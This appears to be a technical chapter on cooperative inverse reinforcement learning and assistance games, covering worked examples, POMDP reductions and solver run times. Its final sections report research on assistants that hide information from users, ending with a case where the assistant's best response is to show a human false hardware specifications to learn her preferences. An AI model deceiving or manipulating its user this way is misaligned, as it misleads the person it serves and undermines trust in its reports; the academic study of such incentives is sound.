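Teaching and learning are not part of the definition of a CIRL game. The human has a reason to teach, and the assistant to learn, because a better-informed assistant obtains more of the reward they share. In research on optimal teaching, the teacher's objective is the learner's progress, whereas in a CIRL game the human teaches only as far as doing so increases the shared reward.

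### The tea-and-coffee game with two players

The tea-and-coffee game is small enough to solve by listing the human's four policies and finding the assistant's best response to each.

| Fetches for tea | Fetches for coffee | Assistant's best response | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | cup | always brew tea | 4.4 |
| strainer | strainer | always brew tea | 3.0 |
| cup | strainer | tea for a cup, coffee for a strainer | 5.2 |
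| strainer | cup | tea for a strainer, coffee for a cup | 5.4 |

In the best pair, she fetches the strainer when she wants tea and the cup when she wants coffee, and the assistant brews accordingly. The pair's value is 0.6 × (1 + 4) + 0.4 × (2 + 4) = 5.4, compared with 4.4 for the literal human and 6 for an assistant that knows θ. She gives up one point every time she wants tea, which lowers the average by 0.6, but the assistant never brews the wrong drink, which raises it by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

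Which signal is best depends on the prior. If tea has probability $p$, using the strainer for tea is worth $5p + 6(1-p) = 6 - p$, and using it for coffee is worth $6p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 2p$. The second is larger when $p$ is above two thirds. The optimal policy pair then has her fetch a tea strainer to show that she wants coffee, because that way she fetches the less useful object only for the rarer drink. The shared prior matters partly because a human who puts the probability of tea at 0.6 and an assistant that puts it at 0.7 could each solve the game correctly and end up with opposite signals.

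### Paperclips and staples

To compare their game with ordinary IRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a special case called apprenticeship CIRL. It has a learning phase, in which the human and the assistant take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the assistant acts alone. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. In the learning phase, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. In the deployment phase, the assistant makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

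The last phase is the easiest to analyse. The assistant will learn nothing more about θ, so it only has to maximise its expected reward under its present belief. If it makes $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, this is

$$E[\theta p + (1-\theta) q] = E[\theta]\, p + (1 - E[\theta])\, q,$$

which depends on the belief only through its mean. Their theorem states this for apprenticeship games in general: in the deployment phase, the best policy is the one that would be best if θ were equal to its mean. For example, if the assistant believes that θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/3, it should act as though θ were 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, worth 75, rather than 50 of each, worth 50. The calculation uses the fact that the reward is linear in θ. With other rewards the assistant has to average the reward functions themselves. An assistant that could still ask a question would also need to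 know how spread out its belief was, since that determines whether an answer is worth having.

In the learning phase, a literal human picks whatever gives the most immediate reward. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. Suppose the assistant assumes this and responds as well as it can. After seeing two staples, it believes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. After seeing two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. After seeing one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50 instead of the 45 it would get from making 90 of either.

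A human who knows how the assistant will respond is choosing between three totals: 92 staples, 51 staples and 51 paperclips, or 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The second is best when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for instance, the human's own output is worth 1.02 if she makes two staples and only 1 if she makes one of each. But the assistant responds to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 and raises the value of the assistant's by 4.1.

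The assistant's policy is a best response to the literal human, but a human facing that assistant can do better than act literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a theorem that in some apprenticeship games, a human does better by not giving an expert demonstration to an assistant built to learn from one. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption IRL relies on.

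The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the gain from teaching in this one is tiny. Averaged over θ, the literal human and her assistant earn 69.0, and the teaching human and her assistant earn about 69.27. An assistant that knew θ would bring the total to about 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of the small loss caused by the assistant not knowing θ.

Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the assistant having different actions. It does in this example. If both could choose among the assistant's three options, the literal human would make 50 of each for exactly the values of θ at which the assistant should, so the assistant could copy her. Copying also works whenever each player chooses once and both have the same options. Teaching becomes useful when the assistant has to do something other than what it saw the human do.

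The stakes are higher in the block-building example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A human and a robot have two blocks left to place, one each, and the human goes first. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side. The other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts with belief $b$ in the first shape and assumes a literal human, who would choose at random between the two orders. If she places her block at the side, its belief rises to

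$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then completes the second shape, and it does the same if she places her block on top, so a person who wants the first shape cannot get it.

People who want the second shape can fix this by always putting their block on top, so that a block at the side can only mean the first. They lose nothing by doing so, because they were indifferent between the two orders. A theorem in the same work covers games in which every goal has its own signal and using it loses no reward. In those games, one round of best responses that starts from a literal human and an assistant built for her reaches an optimal policy pair. In the tea-and-coffee game, using the signal loses some reward, and the alternating search can stay at 4.4.

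### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation of robot navigation. For the first half of the game, the human steers a robot around a grid while the robot observes. For the second half, the robot starts from a random position and steers itself. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and θ is the list of weights, which can be positive or negative. Each feature is strongest at a known location and fades with distance.

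The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, a method that treats a demonstrator as noisily optimal and so regards paths with higher rewards as more probable. One simulated human gave expert demonstrations, maximising reward along the way. The other used an approximate best response to the robot's method. It chose the path $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

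Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. $\phi_\theta$ is the average feature total that the robot expects from someone with her preferences θ. The second term penalizes a path whose features differ from this average, and η sets how much the penalty counts. A robot that tries to match the features it has seen will learn more from a path with a small penalty.

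In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where that square is and little else. The teaching human visits both areas of high reward, so the robot infers a reward map much closer to the true one.

They drew 500 values of θ at random for each number of features and gave the same ones to both simulated humans. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot would earn if it knew θ minus the reward it earns with what it inferred. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, gives the averages:

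| Measure | Features | Expert demonstration | Teaching demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret | 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance between true and inferred rewards | 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance between true and inferred rewards | 10 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed almost all of the regret with three features and about three quarters of it with ten, although with ten the inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones. The robot can't infer ten weights accurately from a single path, but it seems to learn enough to find the good squares.

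The robot used the same method with both humans and did not account for one of them teaching, so the whole improvement came from the teacher's behavior. Teaching helped even though the human and the robot had the same moves available, because the robot started its own run from a different place and couldn't just repeat what it had seen.

A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expects the teaching human to be. At one extreme, the robot assumes that she moves at random, so it learns nothing about θ from her path. At the other, it assumes that she always takes the best path, which is the same for many values of θ, so she can't show which value is hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes. Beyond some point, assuming that the human is more competent leaves her fewer ways to teach the robot.

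All the humans in these experiments were programs. The teaching human knew which learning method the robot used and could calculate what the robot expected to see, and the experimenters tuned η in advance. Few real users could do the same. One of the NIPS reviewers criticised the lack of real data, and another asked whether the result came from letting the human demonstrate only one path. That limit probably explains part of the result, since an expert who started from several positions would have shown the robot more of the grid. The experiment shows that when a robot learns by IRL from one short demonstration, the human has an incentive to teach, and that this incentive can be large.

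Only the human adapted in the grid experiment, but both players adapt in the thesis's cooking game, where their policies come from solving the CIRL game. The human wants one of several recipes, and the two players prepare the ingredients together. In the version with two recipes, a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup needs one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with the meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal policy pair, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. She waits instead of preparing bread because bread would fit either recipe. This wastes her turn, but the assistant can infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. The optimal pairs made the right recipe every time. When a literal human was paired with an assistant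 that assumed the human was literal, they failed in up to half of the games, depending on the number of recipes.

### Reaching an optimal pair

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished computing an optimal policy pair from solving the game. The optimal pair is the best that the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and the calculation treats both as though someone could program them. They called programming a person "clearly infeasible in reality", though they thought the calculation might help in training people to be better teachers. They left to future research the question of how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

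Teaching can lower the score if the human and the assistant follow different equilibria. The tea-and-coffee game has equilibria worth 4.4, 5.2 and 5.4, and the strainer has opposite meanings in the better two. If the human fetches the strainer for tea and the assistant takes it to mean coffee, it brews the wrong drink every time. They then earn only the points for the object, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, far less than the 4.4 they would have earned if she had never tried to teach. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that CIRL games can have equilibria of different value. He adds that even an optimal assistant can fail, because it is easy to build games with several optimal pairs of policies in which the assistant interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways.

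Ten years after the original paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studied this question for games that the same two players repeat many times. Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers. In each round the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward, which the original game hides from it. The human's algorithm uses her preferences so far to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player. She follows her own policy, and the algorithm changes the pair only rarely. The assistant's algorithm tries out responses to each of her actions and keeps those that earn high rewards. Because her policy stays the same for long stretches, the assistant has time to learn what her actions mean.

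Over many rounds, their average reward is at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed policy pair would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This worst-case guarantee can be weak. In the tea-and-coffee game, 63% of the best pair's 5.4 is 3.4, which is less than a literal human and her assistant get without any signalling. The players also no longer need to agree on a policy pair before they start, but the human still has to follow her half of the method, and a designer can program only the assistant.

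## How a CIRL game reduces from a Dec-POMDP to a POMDP

We can solve the tea-and-coffee game by listing every policy pair because there are only sixteen. Larger games need a better method, and general algorithms for Dec-POMDPs are too slow for most of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a planner can instead find an optimal policy pair for a CIRL game by solving a POMDP. The decision-maker in that POMDP is an imaginary third party who instructs both players. In the assistance POMDP, by contrast, the assistant is the decision-maker and the human's policy is an input.

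### A CIRL game written as a Dec-POMDP

Any CIRL game fits the definition of a Dec-POMDP once θ becomes part of the state:

- A state is a pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states.
- The transition function changes $s$ according to $T$ and never changes θ.
- The reward is $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends only on the state and the two actions.
- After each step, the human observes the new world state, both actions and θ. The assistant observes the same things except θ.
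- The starting distribution is $P_0$.

The players must also receive an observation before their first move, which the modeller can provide by adding an opening step in which actions have no effect. Each pair of policies then has the same expected reward in the Dec-POMDP as in the game.

Any algorithm that solves Dec-POMDPs therefore also solves CIRL games, so CIRL games can't be harder than Dec-POMDPs. They could be much easier, because this construction produces only Dec-POMDPs in which the observations contain no noise and the human sees everything the assistant sees.

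### Why planning backwards fails with two players

A planner can solve an MDP or a POMDP by starting at the last step and working backwards. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why this works using the idea of an information state, which is a summary of what the decision-maker has seen that is sufficient to predict the present reward and the next summary. The state is such a summary in an MDP, and the belief is in a POMDP. Given the summary, the rule that chose the earlier actions doesn't affect a plan's expected future reward, so the planner can settle the last step before deciding the first.

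With two players, the best action at a later step can depend on the rules used earlier. In the tea-and-coffee game, the human's rule for fetching a cup affects what the assistant can infer from the cup, and so which drink it should brew. A planner working backwards reaches the brewing step before it has chosen the fetching rule.

### The imaginary coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, solved this problem by changing what the planner chooses. They imagined a coordinator who sees only the common information, which is what all the players have observed and know that they have all observed. At each step, the coordinator gives each player a prescription, a rule mapping that player's private information to an action, and the player follows it.

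In a small example, two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, and then choose one of two actions. Each player can see four combinations of bits, so it has $2^4 = 16$ policies, and a search through every pair of policies evaluates 256 pairs. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the shared bit. Each problem has four prescriptions per player and therefore 16 pairs, so the coordinator evaluates 32 pairs in total.

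Nayyar and colleagues prove that any policy pair can be converted into a coordinator policy with the same expected total reward, and vice versa. Given the common information, each player's policy reduces to a rule that maps private information to an action, and the coordinator could prescribe that rule. In the other direction, the coordinator's prescriptions depend only on common information, so the players can work them out themselves without an actual coordinator.

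The coordinator is a single decision-maker, and they show that its problem is a POMDP:

- The hidden state is the state of the world together with everything the players know privately.
- The action is a set of prescriptions, one for each player.
- The observation is whatever has just become common information.

The coordinator solves the problem of earlier rules because those rules are now its own past actions. It knows which prescriptions it gave, so it can work out what a player's action reveals about that player's private information. Planning backwards works again, with the coordinator's belief as the information state. The players have optimal policies in which each action depends only on the player's private information and this common belief.

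In the tea-and-coffee game, let $b$ be the coordinator's belief in tea when the assistant is about to brew. The assistant has no private information, so its prescription is just a drink, and the better drink earns

$$V_2(b) = 4\max(b,\, 1-b).$$

This solves the second step for every belief, whatever the human did first. At the first step, the coordinator compares four rules for the human. "Cup for either drink" earns 2 and leaves the belief at 0.6, for a total of $2 + V_2(0.6) = 4.4$. "Strainer for tea, cup for coffee" earns only 1.4 on average at the first step, but it moves the belief to 1 or 0, where the second step is worth 4, for a total of 5.4. The other two rules total 5.2 and 3.0.

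### Why the hidden state stays small in a CIRL game

The coordinator method applies to a wide range of Dec-POMDPs, but the resulting POMDP is often enormous. Its hidden state includes everything the players have seen in private, which can grow at every step. If each player has received ten private observations, each with two possible values, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories per player and 1,048,576 pairs of histories. The coordinator needs a belief over every combination of a history pair and a state of the world. A prescription lists an action for each of a player's 1,024 histories, so even with only two actions, one player has $2^{1024}$ possible prescriptions, a number with 309 digits.

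Players can keep the hidden state from growing by sharing their observations after a delay, so that only the most recent ones are private. But *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves that finding the best policies for two agents is NP-hard even when the delay is a single step, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The proof uses a game that lasts only one step, so the sharing comes too late to help.

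In a CIRL game, the private information doesn't grow, because it consists only of θ. In Nayyar and colleagues' basic model, players share only past data, but they extend it to players who receive a common observation at each step. In a CIRL game, that observation is the current world state. The coordinator's hidden state is then $(s,\theta)$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as a theorem. For any CIRL game, there is a POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states in which, for any pair of policies in the game, some policy has the same expected reward. In a general Dec-POMDP, ten private binary observations per player multiply the number of hidden states by about a million, but in a CIRL game the number stays the same over ten steps.

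The assistant sees only the common information, so the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as the assistant's. This belief changes as it does in the assistance POMDP, except that the rule the coordinator prescribed for the human replaces her fixed policy. When she acts, the update assigns zero probability to every value of θ for which the rule prescribed a different action, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

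As a corollary, every CIRL game has an optimal policy pair that depends on the past only through the current world state and the assistant's belief. The assistant needs only these two things, and the human also needs θ. The human can work out the assistant's belief exactly, because she has seen everything the assistant has and the solution assumes that she knows both policies. The players therefore avoid the regress of beliefs about beliefs that arises in the two-agent tiger problem.

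The corollary covers optimal pairs of policies, and doesn't guarantee that the assistant's belief about θ is enough for a best response to any human policy. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one player's policy uses the whole common history, the other may need the whole history to predict it. For example, if a person changes how she signals after the assistant makes two mistakes in a row, an assistant that remembers only its belief about θ may not know which way of signalling she is using. Real people may have such habits, even though an optimal pair can avoid them.

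The method also requires that common information never shrinks, because the coordinator's belief update is invalid if the players can forget part of it. A human player may not meet this requirement, since she may not remember what she did twenty steps ago.

In comments that NIPS published, a reviewer of the CIRL paper asked for a formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP and complained that the paper and its supplement described the states differently. Part of the confusion may arise because the paper discusses two problems. In the first, finding an optimal policy pair, the hidden state is $(s,\theta)$. In the second, finding the human's best response to an assistant that uses IRL, the state must also include the assistant's belief, because that determines what the assistant does next. The human knows $s$, $\theta$ and the assistant's belief, so her problem is an MDP with infinitely many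 states.

### How much easier a CIRL game is

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduction as an exponential decrease in complexity. That is right about the hidden state, but they also mention that the POMDP has a much larger set of actions. The coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule for the human, and a rule contains one action for every value of θ. The number of choices at each step is therefore

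$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|.$$

If each player has four actions and there are ten possible goals, the POMDP has $4^{10} \times 4 = 4{,}194{,}304$ actions. An eleventh goal would raise this to nearly 17 million. The reduction avoids a hidden state that grows exponentially with time, but in exchange the action set grows exponentially with the number of goals.

The paper's introduction compares the POMDP with a "NEXP-hard bound" from Bernstein and colleagues, who proved it for general Dec-POMDPs years before anyone had defined a CIRL game. Their result does not establish that CIRL games are NEXP-hard, because writing a CIRL game as a Dec-POMDP shows only that it is no harder than the general problem. Showing that it is equally hard would require turning every Dec-POMDP, or every tiling puzzle from Bernstein and colleagues' proof, into a CIRL game. The puzzle in that proof gives each agent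 a private location, but the assistant in a CIRL game has no private information.

The argument that puts POMDPs in PSPACE also applies to CIRL games with a short horizon and an explicit list of goals, because a rule for the human is only a list of $|\Theta|$ actions. So these games are not NEXP-hard unless PSPACE equals NEXP, which theorists don't expect.

CIRL games are still hard to solve. Even a game with one round, ten goals and four actions per player has $4^{10} \times 4^4$ policy pairs, about 268 million, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' limit of about 63% on what an efficient algorithm can guarantee applies to games of this kind. General Dec-POMDPs are harder. As *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes, the hardness result for them extends to approximate solutions, and many of them have no common information for a coordinator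 to use.

### Removing the human's rules from the search

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) avoids the large action set by using the fact that the human in a CIRL game has complete information. If she also knows how the assistant will respond to each of her actions, she can work out her best action directly, so the planner doesn't have to search through possible rules for her behavior.

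The paper's method builds on value iteration for POMDPs, which works backwards through conditional plans. A conditional plan for the assistant is a pair $\sigma = (a^R, v)$, where $a^R$ is the action to take now and $v$ is a function that maps what the assistant sees to the plan it follows next. In the cooking game, which comes from this paper and also appears in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, one plan is to prepare meat now, then bread if the human has prepared bread, or tomatoes if she has prepared tomatoes.

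Suppose the assistant is going to follow σ. For a human with goal θ in world state $s$, taking action $a^H$ and acting as well as possible afterwards is worth

$$Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H) = R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta).$$

Here $\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta)$ is the value of the plan that the assistant will follow next. The planner already knows it, because it is working backwards. The value of σ itself is then

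$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

This is the modified Bellman update. (Malik and colleagues write it for rewards that depend only on the state, but the argument is the same.)

The update loses nothing compared with a search through all the rules. For a fixed plan σ and a belief $b$, the best rule δ for the human earns

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\sigma(s,\theta,\delta(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H).$$

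The two sides are equal because each term in the sum depends only on the action that the rule gives for that term's value of θ, so the planner can choose the actions one goal at a time. With ten goals and four actions, the planner would have to compare 1,048,576 rules to compute the left-hand side, but needs only 40 numbers to compute the right-hand side.

The coordinator can't take this shortcut while it plans with beliefs, because what happens after an action depends on the new belief, which depends on the whole rule. For example, if coffee drinkers start fetching the strainer, fetching it no longer clearly signals that a person wants tea. The best action for one goal therefore depends on the actions chosen for the others. Fixing the assistant's plan first removes this dependence, because the plan already determines how the assistant responds to a strainer.

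In the tea-and-coffee game the assistant has four plans. For each plan and each drink, the human picks the object that gives her the higher total:

| Assistant's plan | Value if she wants tea | Value if she wants coffee | Average when tea has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always tea | 6 (cup) | 2 (cup) | 4.4 |
| always coffee | 2 (cup) | 6 (cup) | 3.6 |
| tea for a cup, coffee for a strainer | 6 (cup) | 4 (strainer) | 5.2 |
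| tea for a strainer, coffee for a cup | 5 (strainer) | 6 (cup) | 5.4 |

The best average is 5.4, as before. The table also shows that the planner can discard the first two plans whatever the prior is, because "always tea" never does better than the third plan and "always coffee" never does better than the fourth. The alternating search could get stuck on "always tea" because it improved one player's policy at a time, while here the planner considers the human's response to every plan before choosing one.

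Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with the modified update finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game. The update reduces the number of actions available to the planner from $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ to $|A^R|$, and the time and memory for one backward step fall by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

The update can also handle a human who makes mistakes, such as a Boltzmann-rational one. Instead of taking the maximum over her actions, the planner can average over them using any probabilities that depend on their values $Q_\sigma$. She still takes the assistant's future responses into account, unlike the literal human. Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the real human doesn't behave as the assistant's model predicts.

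### Run times

They compared the two versions of exact value iteration on the cooking game. With two ingredients, each player has three actions at each step, since it can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. The number of recipes is the number of possible values of θ.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Two-step plans, standard method | Standard method | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
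| 2 | 27 | 531,441 | 4.448 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 81 | 43,046,721 | 394.546 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 243 | about 3.5 billion | out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | 729 | about 282 billion | out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | about 23 trillion | out of memory | 0.307 s |

With three recipes the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. With four, the standard method used up the computer's 16 GB of memory.

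The number of possible plans, which follows from the rules of the game, helps explain the running times. A two-step plan has a first action and a second action for each of the human's three possible responses, so $k$ actions give $k^4$ plans before the program discards any. For the standard method, going from two recipes to three multiplies the number of plans by 81, and the measured time rose by a factor of 89. The modified update has three actions, and so 81 two-step plans, regardless of the number of recipes. Its time still rises with the number of recipes because it evaluates each plan for every recipe.

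Even with the modified update, the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of ingredients and with the horizon, because extra actions for the human add branches to every plan. Malik and colleagues found that both methods scaled much worse with more ingredients than with more recipes. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified update took five seconds.

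The same update can be built into two approximate algorithms for larger games. Point-based value iteration computes plans only for a selection of beliefs. Given an hour on the cooking game with five ingredients, the standard version found a policy with a value of 0, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The modified version also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients. The other algorithm, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, 30,000 simulations gave an average value of 0.631 with the modified update and 0.429 without it. The spread was about 0.2 either way in both cases, so this comparison is less decisive than the run times for exact value iteration.

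One of the games they solved had about $10^{10}$ states, far too many to solve by listing policies. But every experiment had only a small number of possible goals, and the modified update still needs a value for each one. It couldn't run on Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where the goal is one of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, unless something replaced the list of goals.

### What the human's policy must depend on

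Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the human's policy depends only on the world state and θ. They say this loses nothing in principle because earlier results, for which they cite the CIRL paper, show that some optimal human policy has this form. But the corollary in that paper is weaker, since it lets both policies depend on the assistant's belief as well. As the derivation of the modified update shows, the belief matters to the human because her best action depends on how the assistant will respond, which depends on what it believes.

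The following counterexample is my own. The human has one of four goals, each equally likely. The game lasts at most three steps. At each step she presses a red or a blue button, with no loss of points, while the assistant either waits or names a goal. Naming a goal ends the game and scores 1 point if the goal is right and 0 otherwise. The assistant can therefore see at most two presses before it has to answer. The world state stays the same until the game ends and doesn't include the current time step.

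If the human's policy depends only on the world state and θ, she must use the same rule for both presses. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that she presses red when her goal is θ. The assistant's best answer to each sequence of presses is the goal most likely to have produced it, so the probability of success is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[\max_\theta p_\theta^2 + 2\max_\theta p_\theta(1-p_\theta) + \max_\theta (1-p_\theta)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{4}\left[1 + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + 1\right] = \tfrac{5}{8}.$$

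The middle term covers red–blue and blue–red, which are equally likely for any given goal, so the assistant learns the same thing from either. The players can succeed with probability 5/8 if the human always presses red for one goal, always presses blue for another and chooses at random for a third. If she never randomises, they succeed only half the time.

A human who keeps track of the assistant's belief can do better. At first the assistant considers all four goals equally likely, and she presses red for goal 1 or 2 and blue for goal 3 or 4. Her second press separates the two goals that are left. If they are 1 and 2, she presses red for 1 and blue for 2, and if they are 3 and 4, she presses red for 3 and blue for 4. The assistant then names the right goal every time.

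Adding a clock to the state would fix this example, because the human could then use one rule for the first press and another for the second. But a clock isn't always enough. Suppose there are three equally likely goals. In the first round, a screen shows one of them at random, and the human has to press "yes" or "no" to say whether it is hers, with a heavy penalty for a false answer. In the second round, the screen is blank and she can press red or blue without penalty. At most two goals are still possible by then, so a human who remembers what the assistant has learned can always tell it which is hers. If she goes only by the clock, the blank screen and her own goal, she has to give each goal a fixed colour, and two of the three must share one. When the screen has shown the third goal and hers is one of those two, the assistant has to guess, so the players succeed at most 8/9 of the time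 overall.

A modeller could make the claim hold by including the game's history in the world state, but this would add many more states. None of this affects AssistanceZero's measured results, which are for best responses to particular human models. However, requiring the human's policy to depend only on the world state and θ can rule out every optimal policy pair. The loss may be small in Minecraft, where the half-built house shows much of what the assistant has had a chance to learn. It is likely to be larger in tasks where the human's signals don't change the world state.

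## The view that both sides hold private information

A CIRL game reduces to a manageable POMDP because the assistant has no private information. That assumption fits badly with the AI assistants people use. A chatbot that searches the web reads whole pages and returns a summary, and a coding agent runs commands whose output the user may never open. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that the original ChatGPT could process 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro could process two million, or roughly 100,000 lines of code. They expect people to see less and less of what their assistants see and do. The person still knows what she wants, so both sides have private information, which the general Dec-POMDP allows for.

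### Partially observable assistance games

Emmons and colleagues study the partially observable assistance game, which is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, \{\Omega^H, \Omega^R\}, O, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

The observation sets $\Omega^H$ and $\Omega^R$ and the observation function $O$ work as in any Dec-POMDP, and everything else comes from CIRL. Unlike CIRL, this game does not assume that both players see the world state and each other's actions.

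Without that assumption, the human can no longer work out what the assistant believes, because it may have read a file that she hasn't. The imaginary coordinator's hidden state no longer stays small, because both players now have private histories. Finding an optimal policy pair also becomes harder in the worst case. It is NEXP-hard, because a partially observable assistance game with only one possible value of θ is a two-player Dec-POMDP, so the hardness proof of Bernstein and colleagues applies directly. If the players could share all their private information, the game would become a POMDP again.

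If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can still form sound beliefs about the world by treating the assistant as part of her environment, as the assistant treats her in an assistance POMDP, and updating by Bayes' rule. Emmons and colleagues show that her beliefs are then calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. If the assistant hides things from her, she becomes less certain but isn't misled, so they call such hiding "interference" rather than "deception".

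### Hiding lines from a list

An action by the assistant is observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that would have given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise, without knowing the state. For example, a full list is more informative than the same list without its third line, because anyone with the full list can cross out that line.

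Even an assistant that acts in the human's interests would sometimes take such an action. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which a person wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. Of the ten versions, some are available, and some are compatible with the other software on her machine. She asks for a list of the available versions and picks one, which earns 1 point if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise. The assistant alone knows which versions are compatible, and it can only hide versions from the list.

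If the assistant hides nothing, the human has to guess, and she succeeds about 53% of the time when every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely. If the assistant hides the incompatible versions, she always succeeds. In every optimal policy pair in this game, the assistant takes observation-interfering actions. The human doesn't have to know about the filter, since she only has to pick something from the list.

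This seems to violate the rule that more information never makes a decision-maker worse off. The rule does hold for individual actions when the assistant has no private information. If an optimal assistant hides something from a human who has already seen everything the assistant has seen, she can work out what it would have hidden. The assistant could therefore show her everything, and she could ignore that part and choose as before. She can't do this in the CUDA game because she learns which versions are compatible from the assistant's choice of lines, so if it showed her every line, she wouldn't know which to ignore.

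Emmons and colleagues recover the rule by comparing whole policies. A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, the assistant could have chosen its actions in a different way that had the same effect on the world and the reward but told the human more. This definition assumes that the human knows how the assistant chooses its actions. If she knows that it removes incompatible versions, she can tell from the short list which versions will work, which she couldn't tell from the full list. The filter therefore interferes at the level of actions but not at the level of policies. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level.

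How reassuring this is depends on whether users actually know their assistant's policy. A user who doesn't know about the filter will still install a version that works. But she may also wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable and tell a colleague so, which the game's reward doesn't measure.

The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it can tell her everything it has seen. There is then an optimal pair of policies in which it shows the full list and says which versions will work. The proof assumes that messages take no effort to read and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail sometimes, even when the assistant can write to her in plain text.

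### Finding out what a literal human wants

An assistant may also interfere to learn something from the human. Suppose she has to choose between two machines for a computing job, one with AMD processors (CPUs) and the other with Intel CPUs, and getting the brand she prefers is worth 1. Later the assistant will have to choose for her between a CPU machine and one built around graphics processors (GPUs), and getting the type she prefers is worth 10. The assistant doesn't know either preference.

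A literal human picks her favourite brand, which tells the assistant nothing about the type she prefers. If the two preferences are independent and equally likely to go either way, they earn 1 now and 5 later on average, for a total of 6. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of the machines appears to have GPUs. She then chooses by type, so the assistant learns which type she prefers. She gets the right brand only half of the time, but the average total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, so the assistant's best response to this human is to show her false specifications.

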